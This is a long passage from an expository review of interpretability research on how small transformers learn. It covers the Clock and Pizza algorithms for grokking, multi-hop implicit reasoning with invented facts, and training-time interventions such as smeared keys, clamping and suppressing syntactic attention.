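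Barez and colleagues report that the idea of two circuits competing under weight decay correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized falls back on memory after further training on too few examples. It also predicted "semi-grokking", in which accuracy on unseen examples rises late but only part of the way.

### A dispute about the algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on remainders after division by 59 and concluded that some used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the method described above the Clock.

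In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4 o'clock, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line. This requires only averages and absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, and no multiplication. But numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look identical although their sums differ.

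The Pizza algorithm's score for the correct answer therefore contains a factor that the Clock's lacks, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant. When they isolated one frequency at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention did not show the pattern. When they mixed the two types of attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on unseen sums, so measuring accuracy could not have revealed which algorithm a network used.

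Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape formed by their inputs across all sums. In hundreds of networks, with either fixed or ordinary attention, the inputs formed the same disc of midpoints. They also formed this disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

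Nanda and colleagues described the Clock algorithm, so this dispute means they may have been wrong about how the network combines the two numbers, even though their formula closely fits its outputs. Their three phases of training do not depend on that step, because both progress measures use only the frequencies in the outputs. The dispute also does not cover every solution. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments passed a strict test for circular representations, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves that nobody had fully explained.

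### Two-hop questions

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, took the same approach to questions that chain two facts. They invented 2,000 entities and used 200 relations to give each entity 20 random facts, for 40,000 facts in all. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together answer when Barack's wife was born. Michelle, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity.

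The training data contained every fact on its own. Wang and colleagues also built two-hop questions from 95% of the facts and added a random selection of these questions to the training data. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop training question. One test used new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-hop training questions, and a second used combinations of isolated facts. These tests correspond to the second and third rows of the table in the example of 1,000 people. In that example, a model that stores its facts twice should pass the first test and fail the second.

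The results matched that pattern. An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the new combinations was still below 10%. That accuracy came close to 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts in the training data. The run just described had a ratio of 7.2. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Each fact can be continued in only about 19 ways, so this training set contained about 95% of all possible questions, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Adding more entities at the same ratio made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its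 size. Modular addition could not have separated the two effects, because the number of possible sums is fixed and more training data always means a larger share of them.

### Why isolated facts fail

To see what changed during grokking, Wang and colleagues applied activation patching to a series of checkpoints. They also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the first fact and store "Michelle" at the position of the first relation, "wife", by layer 5. The upper layers combine "Michelle" with the second relation to look up the year.

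Before grokking began, "Michelle" could already be read from layer 5 with the logit lens, but changing that activation had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking. The second lookup therefore seems to have formed late, and until then the model was probably recalling the answer to each training question directly.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to how much each circuit has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a memorizing circuit needs more than 310,000 entries for the single facts and the two-hop answers. A circuit that stores the facts twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers, needs at most 80,000. Weight decay should favour the smaller circuit, and stronger weight decay did speed up grokking.

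The same circuit explains the failure on isolated facts. The upper layers learn to store a fact only if some training question uses it in the second hop, and no question uses an isolated fact that way. If this is the cause, the model should succeed once its upper layers can use whatever the lower layers have stored. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers share their weights with the first four. The model learned to combine isolated facts, although much more slowly than it learned the other new combinations. This supports the explanation, but sharing weights also halves the number of separate layers in which the model can memorize answers, which may have contributed to the improvement.

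The comparison task, by contrast, requires two facts but no chaining. The model learned attributes such as age for 1,000 entities and had to say, for example, which of two entities was younger. It succeeded with isolated facts as well, again only after grokking. The lower layers looked up both ages at once, at different positions, and the upper layers compared them. Since neither lookup has to wait for the other, a single store of facts is enough. Wang and colleagues worked out this circuit after seeing the result, so they were explaining the success, not predicting it.

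### What the second hop needs

In Wang and colleagues' test, both facts in the question were isolated. If only the second hop needs its own store of facts, a model should be able to use an isolated fact in the first hop. Ye, Yao and colleagues tested the two positions separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) and found three stages. The model first memorized its training data, then learned to answer new combinations of facts that it had seen in other two-hop questions. Finally, it learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the first hop, but it never learned to use one in the second.

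Ye and colleagues then removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question but left them in the first hop. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, while its other answers were unaffected. Facts that appeared more often in the second hop during training became usable there earlier. These results are expected if the model stores facts separately for each hop.

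A model trained only on two-hop questions, without seeing any single fact on its own, still learned to answer new combinations, a result that is harder to guess from the circuit. It must have learned the connections between entities from the questions alone. Training that also included the single facts produced this ability considerably sooner. So whether a model learns individual facts before it can answer two-hop questions is not a reliable test of whether it chains facts.

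Ye and colleagues also asked what changes inside the model when it begins to generalize. The logit lens already identified the bridge entity in 92% of cases before the model could answer more than a few new questions. In the second stage, the lens identified bridges reached through isolated facts in 81% of cases, but the model could not use them. A researcher relying on this method would have concluded far too early that the model could reason.

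A stricter patching test matched the model's behaviour more closely. Ye and colleagues took the activation for a bridge entity from one question and inserted it into an unrelated one. For example, if the activation for "Michelle" replaces the bridge in a question about the employer of Anna's boss, the model should name Michelle's employer. The patch almost never worked in the memorization stage but did later, mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation.

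Around the time the model began to generalize, the activations for the same bridge entity also became similar in direction, whichever first fact led to it. This clustering could explain why the model eventually becomes able to use isolated facts in the first hop. If the activations for "Michelle" are similar whichever fact led to her, the upper layers can apply what they learned from other questions. But the evidence is a correlation, and the patching test does not establish that the clustering causes the improvement.

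### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to three and four hops. In the larger of their two invented worlds, each question starts from one of 100 people and follows relations such as "instructor" or "teacher", with 20 to choose from at every hop. The training data always included all the single facts. The researchers increased the number of multi-hop questions in large steps until a small GPT-2-style model answered more than 80% of unseen questions correctly:

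| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions at the first successful step | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the only amount tested) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

With half that number of four-hop questions, or one million, accuracy was only 6%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. In their smaller world, with 10 relations, the number of questions needed grew fivefold from two hops to three and fourfold from three to four. Three chain lengths and such coarse steps can't establish the exact form of the curve, but the number clearly rises fast. As the chains get longer, the model needs a smaller share of the possible questions, so it is not simply memorizing most of them.

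The longer chain could be difficult because it contains more facts or because it allows more combinations of relations. To separate these causes, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of the four-hop questions. The model still had to chain four facts, but 20,000 training questions were now enough, so the difficulty comes mainly from the number of combinations.

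Questions with more hops also require a deeper model. Probes and patching showed that the four-hop model found the bridge entities one after another, in successively deeper layers. The number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of hops, and Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound which suggests that transformers cannot avoid this growth. Training on shorter questions first and longer ones later substantially reduced the amount of data required, while mixing all lengths from the start helped only a little, but under both methods the amount still grew with the number of hops.

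### Correct answers without a bridge

According to the circuit explanation, a standard transformer should fail to combine isolated facts. Two later studies got transformers to combine such facts by changing only the training data, and they seem to have succeeded in different ways.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts, such as that Bob's mother is Alice and that Alice's boss is Mary, without any two-hop questions. This training doesn't require a model to treat "Alice" the same way as an output and as an input. Lin and colleagues added an "identity bridge", a set of trivial examples in which the model sees "Alice" and must answer "Alice". With these examples, models could name Bob's mother's boss.

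However, the models did not need to identify Alice as an intermediate step. Lin and colleagues obtained the same result with a one-layer model that cannot perform one lookup after another. Each input token has a list of scores for the possible answers, and the model adds up these lists. The token "Alice" has high scores for "Alice", because of the identity examples, and for "Mary", because of the fact about her boss. "Bob" needs a high score for "Alice". Gradient descent tends to find weights that give these lists a common structure, so the list for "Bob" comes to resemble the list for "Alice", including its high score for "Mary". The relations only determine which group of people the answer comes from.

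This shortcut worked almost perfectly when the first hop had one possible relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible relations rose to nine, both in the one-layer model and in standard GPT-2 models. Lin and colleagues interpret the parallel decline as evidence that GPT-2 uses the same shortcut. GPT-2's output scores also have a similar structure, but neither observation rules out that it uses other methods as well.

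The shortcut weakens an inference from the example of 1,000 people. In that example, success on facts known only from one-hop questions was evidence of a single reusable store because the table included only three designs. A model that links Bob directly to Mary would also succeed on those facts.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, built on Wang and colleagues' circuit. They kept the two-hop training questions and showed the model each single fact in an additional format, with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder moves the fact into the positions it would occupy in the second hop of a question. In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, a standard eight-layer transformer then learned to combine isolated facts with perfect accuracy. Without the additional format, its accuracy stayed near zero.

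They tested the ingredients one at a time:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the model failed to combine them.
- When all the other facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in it, the model succeeded partially.
- When the two-hop training questions were missing, the model could not answer new two-hop questions of any kind.

Position alone is therefore not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the model learns to treat the new format as a second hop because the ordinary facts occur both in that format and in two-hop questions, and that this then helps it with the isolated facts. This would also explain why Ye and colleagues' model failed, since its isolated facts never appeared in anything resembling a second hop. But Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy and did not check whether the isolated facts were stored in the upper layers, as the explanation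 requires.

There is some evidence that the model was not using Lin and colleagues' shortcut. When Venuto and Venuto replaced two-hop questions with identity examples, accuracy on new questions was zero. Their world had 20 relations in each hop, well beyond the range where the shortcut had worked. The result was less clear in a world as large as Wang and colleagues'. Accuracy on isolated facts rose there but had not reached 100% when training ended, and showing only some of the isolated facts in the new format did not help.

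### Steps written out

When a model writes a chain of thought, each result returns to it as input, so it does not need a second store. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied how a small transformer learns to reuse its results this way. One of their tasks was parity, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. For the input 1 0 1 1, followed by an end marker, the model should write 1 1 0 1. Each digit it writes depends only on the last digit it wrote and the next digit of the input.

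Before training any model, one can work out how two layers could do this. At each step, the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position. Subtracting that from the current position gives the number of steps taken, and so which input digit comes next. The second layer attends to that digit, and its MLP combines it with the previous result. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head.

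Trained models developed the predicted attention patterns. When the researchers forced attention to follow the ideal pattern exactly, accuracy remained perfect. When they blocked either layer from attending to its target, accuracy fell almost to chance.

Only the last step of the mechanism depends on the task, so a model that has learned an iteration head on one task should learn another quickly. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only the second MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In another experiment, models that spent their first 200 passes on a different step-by-step task learned parity in under 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on parity alone. This is good evidence that the model reuses the circuit, especially because the attention pattern was already in place when the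 task changed.

Models did not always build the iteration head, however. When their vectors were too small for the subtraction, some stored two input digits at every other position and attended only to those positions. Even a one-layer transformer learned to write correct chains for parity, and it must have used a different method.

### Small tables or one large one

A 2026 experiment shows how difficult it can be to get a transformer to work step by step without writing out the steps. The task was to combine symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which has three rotations (including no rotation) and three reflections. A table with 6 × 6 = 36 entries gives the result of combining any two. A model can combine a sequence of six symmetries by using this table repeatedly, or it can memorize the answer to every such sequence, which takes 6⁶ = 46,656 entries.

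The experimenter first tried a task with plus and minus signs, but models solved it by counting the minus signs, which requires no intermediate steps. Counting does not work with symmetries because their order matters. Ordinary transformers still never learned the step-by-step method when they were trained to predict every token in the sequence, as language models normally are. When only the final answer counted towards the loss, they learned at least part of the method in some runs, depending on the random starting weights. Models that had learned the method kept it after returning to normal training. Models that reused the same weights in every layer learned it more easily, which agrees with the effect of weight sharing on two-hop questions.

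Two eight-layer models answered almost every question correctly but worked differently. In one, the logit lens showed the intermediate results in roughly the right order, between layers 1 and 5. This model failed when the experimenter zeroed the activations at the layers where the step-by-step method needed them. The other model showed no intermediate results and did not fail under the same ablation. It began to converge on the answer at layer 3, too early to have completed six steps in sequence.

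The experimenter concluded that the second model had memorized the large table. The evidence rules out the step-by-step method but does not quite prove memorization, because a model could also combine neighbouring symmetries in pairs and then combine the results, which would take only three rounds.

### From invented facts to ordinary text

Control over the data made most of these tests possible. Ye and colleagues generated every question, so they could remove a fact from the second hop and leave it everywhere else. In ordinary text, the same fact appears in many phrasings and alongside many others, so it is much harder to be sure that it never appeared in a given role during training. Invented facts also rule out memorized answers, which are a serious problem in models trained on ordinary text. The survey *Opening the Black Box* cites a study in which performance on multi-hop questions fell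 by nearly a factor of three once direct associations between the subject and the answer were excluded.

It is less certain that ordinary training produces the same circuits. The small models went through the same data many times, often long after they had fitted it, and the data was full of two-hop questions. *Opening the Black Box* reports evidence that natural text contains too few combined facts to trigger grokking of this kind, although adding synthetic ones can supply enough. Names in real text also usually consist of several tokens that other names share. Wang and colleagues tested two-token names and found that grokking took longer but still happened.

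Some evidence suggests that larger models have the same bottleneck. Venuto and Venuto cite experiments on pretrained models in which the bridge entity became available in the early layers but the second lookup happened later. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the failed questions. This result would be expected if the model sometimes finds the bridge too late to use the layers that hold the second fact. It does not show how that arrangement arose, or that separate copies of facts caused it.

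Bare synthetic data may also make models look worse at combining facts than ordinary training would. Lin and colleagues point out that pretrained models can already copy and restate text, so they already have something like the identity bridge. Training only on invented triples does not teach a model that a name means the same thing in its input as in its output.

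## Experiments that change a model's internals while it trains

Experiments with invented facts control the data a model learns from. Researchers can also change the model itself while it trains, by supplying, blocking or weakening one of its internal parts, and compare the outcome with that of an otherwise identical training run.

Ablating a finished model answers a different question, because it tests what the model depends on now, not what it needed in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, describe how a structure can form early in training, lose its function and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. They compare such leftovers to the human tailbone. A part can also help a skill to develop and then become unnecessary. It takes both experiments to tell these cases apart:

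| Role of the part | Remove it from the finished model | Block it throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| The skill always needs it | skill fails | skill does not develop |
| Useless leftover, entangled with other parts | skill fails | skill develops |
| Helps only during learning | skill survives | skill develops late or not at all |
| One of several parts that can do the same job | skill survives | skill develops, perhaps later |

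### The smeared key

Olsson and colleagues tried an intervention after noticing that two changes coincided in their models with more than one layer. Induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. Before that window, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. One-layer models, which are too shallow to form induction heads, showed neither change.

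The models' predictions also changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Even so, something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the window might be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so the match in timing is weaker evidence for those models.

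They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In an ordinary transformer, the key at B contains information about the preceding A only after a previous-token head has copied it there. The researchers built this step into the attention heads by blending each key with the one before it:

new key at position j = σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns its own α, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. When it is 0, every position carries the previous token's key, so a search for A finds B directly and a single layer is enough.

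If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, this "smeared key" should let one-layer models learn in context and make the ability appear earlier in deeper models. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models for the first time, and it appeared earlier in models with two or more layers.

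A strong interpretation of this result is that induction heads cause the improvement. When the researchers changed the point in training at which induction heads formed, the timing of the improvement changed too, which would be hard to explain if the two merely happened to coincide. The one-layer result is also evidence against the idea that the improvement requires layers to work together.

The smeared key could, however, also help other mechanisms, because it gives every head access to the preceding token. The change also made the circuit easier to form and never prevented it from forming. The experiment therefore shows that induction heads can produce the improvement, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning. They rate this evidence as medium for small models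 and weak for large ones.

### Training without a reward for copying

The cautious reading requires the opposite experiment, one that makes induction heads harder to form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to this by changing the loss. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its error on every token that it could have predicted by copying. For example, if "Harry Potter" had already occurred in a passage, the model's prediction of "Potter" after a later "Harry" did not count toward the loss. This removed 31.7% of all tokens from the loss.

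After 5,000 training steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model trained normally. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop in copying accuracy.

Şahin and colleagues then tested in-context learning on 34 tasks that require more than copying. In one, the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model has to complete Egypt with Cairo. Average accuracy was almost the same for the two models, 19.5% without the reward for copying and 20.6% with it. But some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples in the prompt. When they removed the examples containing the correct answer, the model trained without the reward did better, 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models acquired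 the ability at about the same time.

In the ordinary model, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens widened suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but the sudden change disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict. Most of the improvement that accompanies induction heads is therefore better copying, and a model can learn to infer a task from examples without going through the phase change.

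Induction heads may still play a part in these other abilities. One head in the altered model still matched earlier tokens strongly, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and weaker traces of the pattern remained elsewhere. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, including word translation, where the altered model scored 6.1% and the ordinary one 4.3%. The main comparison uses only one training run of each model, though two further pairs of runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

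### Clamping an induction circuit

The smeared-key and altered-loss experiments treat the induction circuit as a single unit. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues intervened on the circuit's parts by clamping chosen activations at ideal values throughout training. They took the idea from optogenetics, a technique for precisely controlling the activity of brain cells.

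Their transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. The researchers used 50 characters and drew the labels again from five possibilities for each prompt, so the model could not succeed by memorizing each character's label.

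The network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gave it 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network also performed well on characters it had never seen.

The researchers supplied different combinations of the circuit's five steps, which run from attending to the previous token to copying the label to the output. To supply the whole matching operation, they fixed the second-layer head's attention entirely on the correct label. To supply copying, they took the head's attention scores for the two labels and used them directly as the model's output scores. In these runs they concentrated on one second-layer head, because a network with only that head active still showed the phase change:

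| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |
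| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

In the product model, learning plateaus while two or more parts remain to be learned, whereas a single remaining part is learned exponentially. By that standard, the circuit has three subcircuits: the previous-token head, matching (which includes reading the query and keys) and copying (which includes reading the values). Earlier researchers had concentrated on explaining matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

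The evidence that the previous-token head is a separate part is less direct, since no run left it as the only thing to learn. The evidence is that a short plateau appeared when the network had to learn both this head and matching, and nearly disappeared when the researchers also supplied the head.

A progress measure would have missed some of this. The researchers gave each checkpoint from normal training a perfect matching operation and measured the loss, which shows how well the model could copy at that point. This measure correctly identified copying as quick to learn, but it still changed suddenly, because in normal training copying receives little useful signal until the other parts are in place. Clamping those parts from the start removes that dependence.

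The three parts also helped explain why some training data delays induction heads. The phase change came later when the data had more classes (characters) or more labels. When the network had to learn only matching, more classes slowed it down but more labels did not, and the reverse was true when it had to learn only copying. With more classes, the network has to tell more items apart when it searches for a match, and with more labels, it has to reproduce more items accurately. Both changes caused a delay when the researchers supplied only the previous-token head, so studying the induction head as a whole would not have separated the two causes.

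These patterns mostly held in five networks with different random starting weights, except that in some, normal training was as fast with 15 labels as with 10. The researchers suggest that a large vocabulary may likewise make induction heads form later in language models, but they did not test this.

### Why removing one head can mislead

All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction-like behaviour. The researchers removed them one at a time from the trained network. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Someone who relied on this test might conclude that no head was important, or that the network did not use induction heads at all.

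The researchers got a clearer result from a different ablation, in which they switched off the whole second layer except for one head. Head 3 alone reached 98%. Head 2 alone reached 75%, although removing it from the full network had almost no effect. The heads add their outputs together, so the remaining heads can make up for the loss of any one. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that each supplied information to one or more of the induction heads.

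Neither ablation shows whether the network needed several heads to learn. To test this, the researchers trained it from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. In the earlier table's terms, each head is one of several parts that can do the same job, and having several speeds up learning.

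Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and emerged first in the full network, which suggests that heads compete to reduce the loss. But Head 1, which emerged second in the full network, was among the slowest when trained alone. It may have learned sooner in the full network because Head 3 had already emerged. We therefore can't predict the order in which heads emerge in a full network just by training each one separately.

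### A circuit that two strategies share

In-context learning lasted in those experiments because the task offered no other way to succeed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on 12,800 classes of characters, each with 20 different drawings. Every class kept the same label throughout training. The prompt always included another drawing from the same class as the final character, together with its label. The network could therefore succeed either by using the label in the prompt or by storing the class labels in its weights.

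The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to tell which strategy the network was using. It would give the swapped label if it relied on the prompt, and the label from training if it relied on its weights. The network first learned to rely on the prompt, then switched to its weights over millions of further examples.

The network ended up with an unexpected hybrid strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. It searched the prompt for the label it had learned to associate with the final character, then copied that label. Its accuracy was 98.7% when the correct label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong character, and little better than chance when the label was missing.

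Both strategies find a label in the prompt and copy it, and the network used the same second layer for both. The researchers showed this by swapping weights between checkpoints of the same run. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. This hardly changed behaviour outside the initial flat period, and checkpoints from the middle of training still relied on the prompt even though the final network did not. They then combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones, and behaviour stayed as it had been at the earlier checkpoint. The switch between strategies therefore took place in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

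The shared layer helps in-context learning develop. When Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, a network trained from scratch went a long time without improving. It learned quickly when its second layer was clamped to the final weights from the original run. So in-context learning had emerged more easily in the original run, where another strategy was also available.

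This test had a possible flaw, because the original network had gone through a period of in-context learning that might have shaped its second layer. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and used its second layer instead. In-context learning still developed, but only if the layer was taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training. Before then the layer was not yet useful, and afterward it was probably too specialized.

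The strategies also compete. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the hybrid-only network and continued training them on the original data. In-context learning appeared and then faded when they started from early checkpoints, but never appeared when they started from late ones. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

### A prediction about persistence

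The researchers extended the product model to two strategies. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)².

In-context learning and the hybrid strategy both require b and c, which correspond to the shared second layer. In-context learning also requires a, while the hybrid strategy requires d, and these represent the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalizes having both a and d. The constant μ is the loss that in-context learning cannot eliminate.

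In their simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. In this simplified version, the loss is 1.1 when all the parts are zero. Learning a, b and c lowers it to 0.1, and only switching from a to d can remove the remaining 0.1. The researchers made d slower to learn by giving its vector more dimensions, so the simulated network acquired in-context learning first and lost it later, as the transformer did.

If μ is zero, the faster strategy eliminates the loss by itself, so switching would not reduce it further. To make μ zero in the transformer, the researchers looked for what made in-context learning less accurate. In-context learning had to match two different drawings of the same character, and the drawing in the prompt varied, while the hybrid strategy always linked a character to the same label. The researchers therefore made the two drawings identical. In-context learning then persisted to the end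 of training, even though the labels were still fixed and the hybrid strategy was still possible.

The same change worked in 12-layer transformers with MLPs and longer prompts, but that evidence is weaker because in-context learning had only partly faded in the unaltered large model by the end of the run. The result supports the prediction that the switch does not happen once the disadvantage is removed. It does not test the equation in detail, because nobody measured μ in a transformer, and identical drawings may also have made in-context learning faster to acquire.

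### Syntactic attention and grammar

The clamping experiments used tiny networks and artificial prompts, but Chen and colleagues intervened in BERT, a language model that learns from English text by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". This syntactic attention appeared abruptly during training, and soon afterwards the model improved at recognizing which of two sentences was grammatical.

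To test whether the grammatical ability depended on it, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

For each related pair, the term uses the largest attention weight that any head places on the link. A positive λ penalizes such attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs each, the results were:

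| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, the model did not show the abrupt improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs syntactic attention to develop its more complex grammatical abilities. The experiment is stronger evidence for this than the order of events alone. Its result was not obvious in advance, because the amount of syntactic attention in normally trained models did not predict how capable they were.

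But a score of 67% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages every head from attending to related words, which are useful for predicting a hidden word whether or not any head specializes in grammar. Part of the damage may come from losing that information.

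Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve the grammar score and made the model worse at predicting words. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears at around step 6,000 in models that cannot use syntactic attention. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty may have let the model benefit from both, though its small advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers lifted the penalty well after step 6,000, syntactic attention never surged as it usually does. Lifting it while the model was partway through acquiring the other strategy produced the worst models. The effect of suppressing part of a model therefore depends on when the suppression begins and ends, which a single ablation of a finished model cannot show.

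### Few interventions on multi-step reasoning

Copying a label and recognizing a grammatical sentence are at most components of reasoning. Few experiments, even in 2025 and 2026, change a model's internals while it learns multi-step reasoning. The obvious experiment would clamp the activations that carry a bridge entity, such as "Alice" in the question about Bob's mother's boss, and test whether the model can still learn to chain facts, but nobody seems to have published one. The weight sharing that helped Wang and colleagues' model combine isolated facts comes closer, but it changes whole layers rather than a single reasoning step.

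Most researchers have observed the relevant circuits without interfering with them. Yao and colleagues, for example, used patching on saved checkpoints to track the parts of their model that find each bridge entity in a chain. The parts for the first, second and third bridges appeared together, around step 17,000. When training began with shorter questions, the part for the first bridge formed during the first stage. These observations show that the order of formation can depend on the order of the data, but not whether the later parts need the earlier ones. Testing that would require blocking one of the parts during training.

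*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that intervene on an intermediate step. With ordinary training, a two-layer transformer got fewer than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples initially included written steps that the researchers gradually removed, so it was large enough for the task.

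To multiply in the usual way, the model has to add up products of digits in each column and carry the excess to the next. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, so the answer is 408. Each column's total, including the carry, determines that digit and the next carry. Bai and colleagues could read these totals fairly accurately from the successful model with a linear probe, but much less accurately from the failed one.

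They then added a second loss that rewarded the model if a linear probe could read the running total from its activations at each digit. The model received no written steps, yet its accuracy rose to 99%. This suggests that ordinary training failed because the model did not learn to represent the running totals. With ordinary training, it had learned the first digits and the last one but not the middle ones, which depend on the most products.

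This is a stronger test than probing alone because the researchers changed the intermediate result and observed the effect on learning. However, the extra loss also gave the model information it would not normally receive about which quantities to compute. The experiment identifies an obstacle and a way around it, but it does not show how a model trained on ordinary text does arithmetic, or that a lack of intermediate results explains its failures on other multi-step problems.

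### Does an altered model learn in the normal way?

The main objection to all these experiments is that an intervention may lead a model to a solution it would never learn by itself. In the clamping experiments, for example, a network learned to subtract the wrong label when the researchers forced a head to attend to that label. The researchers sometimes saw this solution in ordinary training when there were only two possible labels, but not when there were more. They suspect that it works too poorly in its early stages for gradient descent to build it up. A network can therefore easily complete a circuit once an experimenter has supplied part of it, even if it would not normally learn that circuit.

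Clamping can also make the remaining task easier or harder. When the researchers supplied the previous-token head, they made the task easier by keeping its output separate from the original tokens, whereas a normal network has to separate the two itself. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

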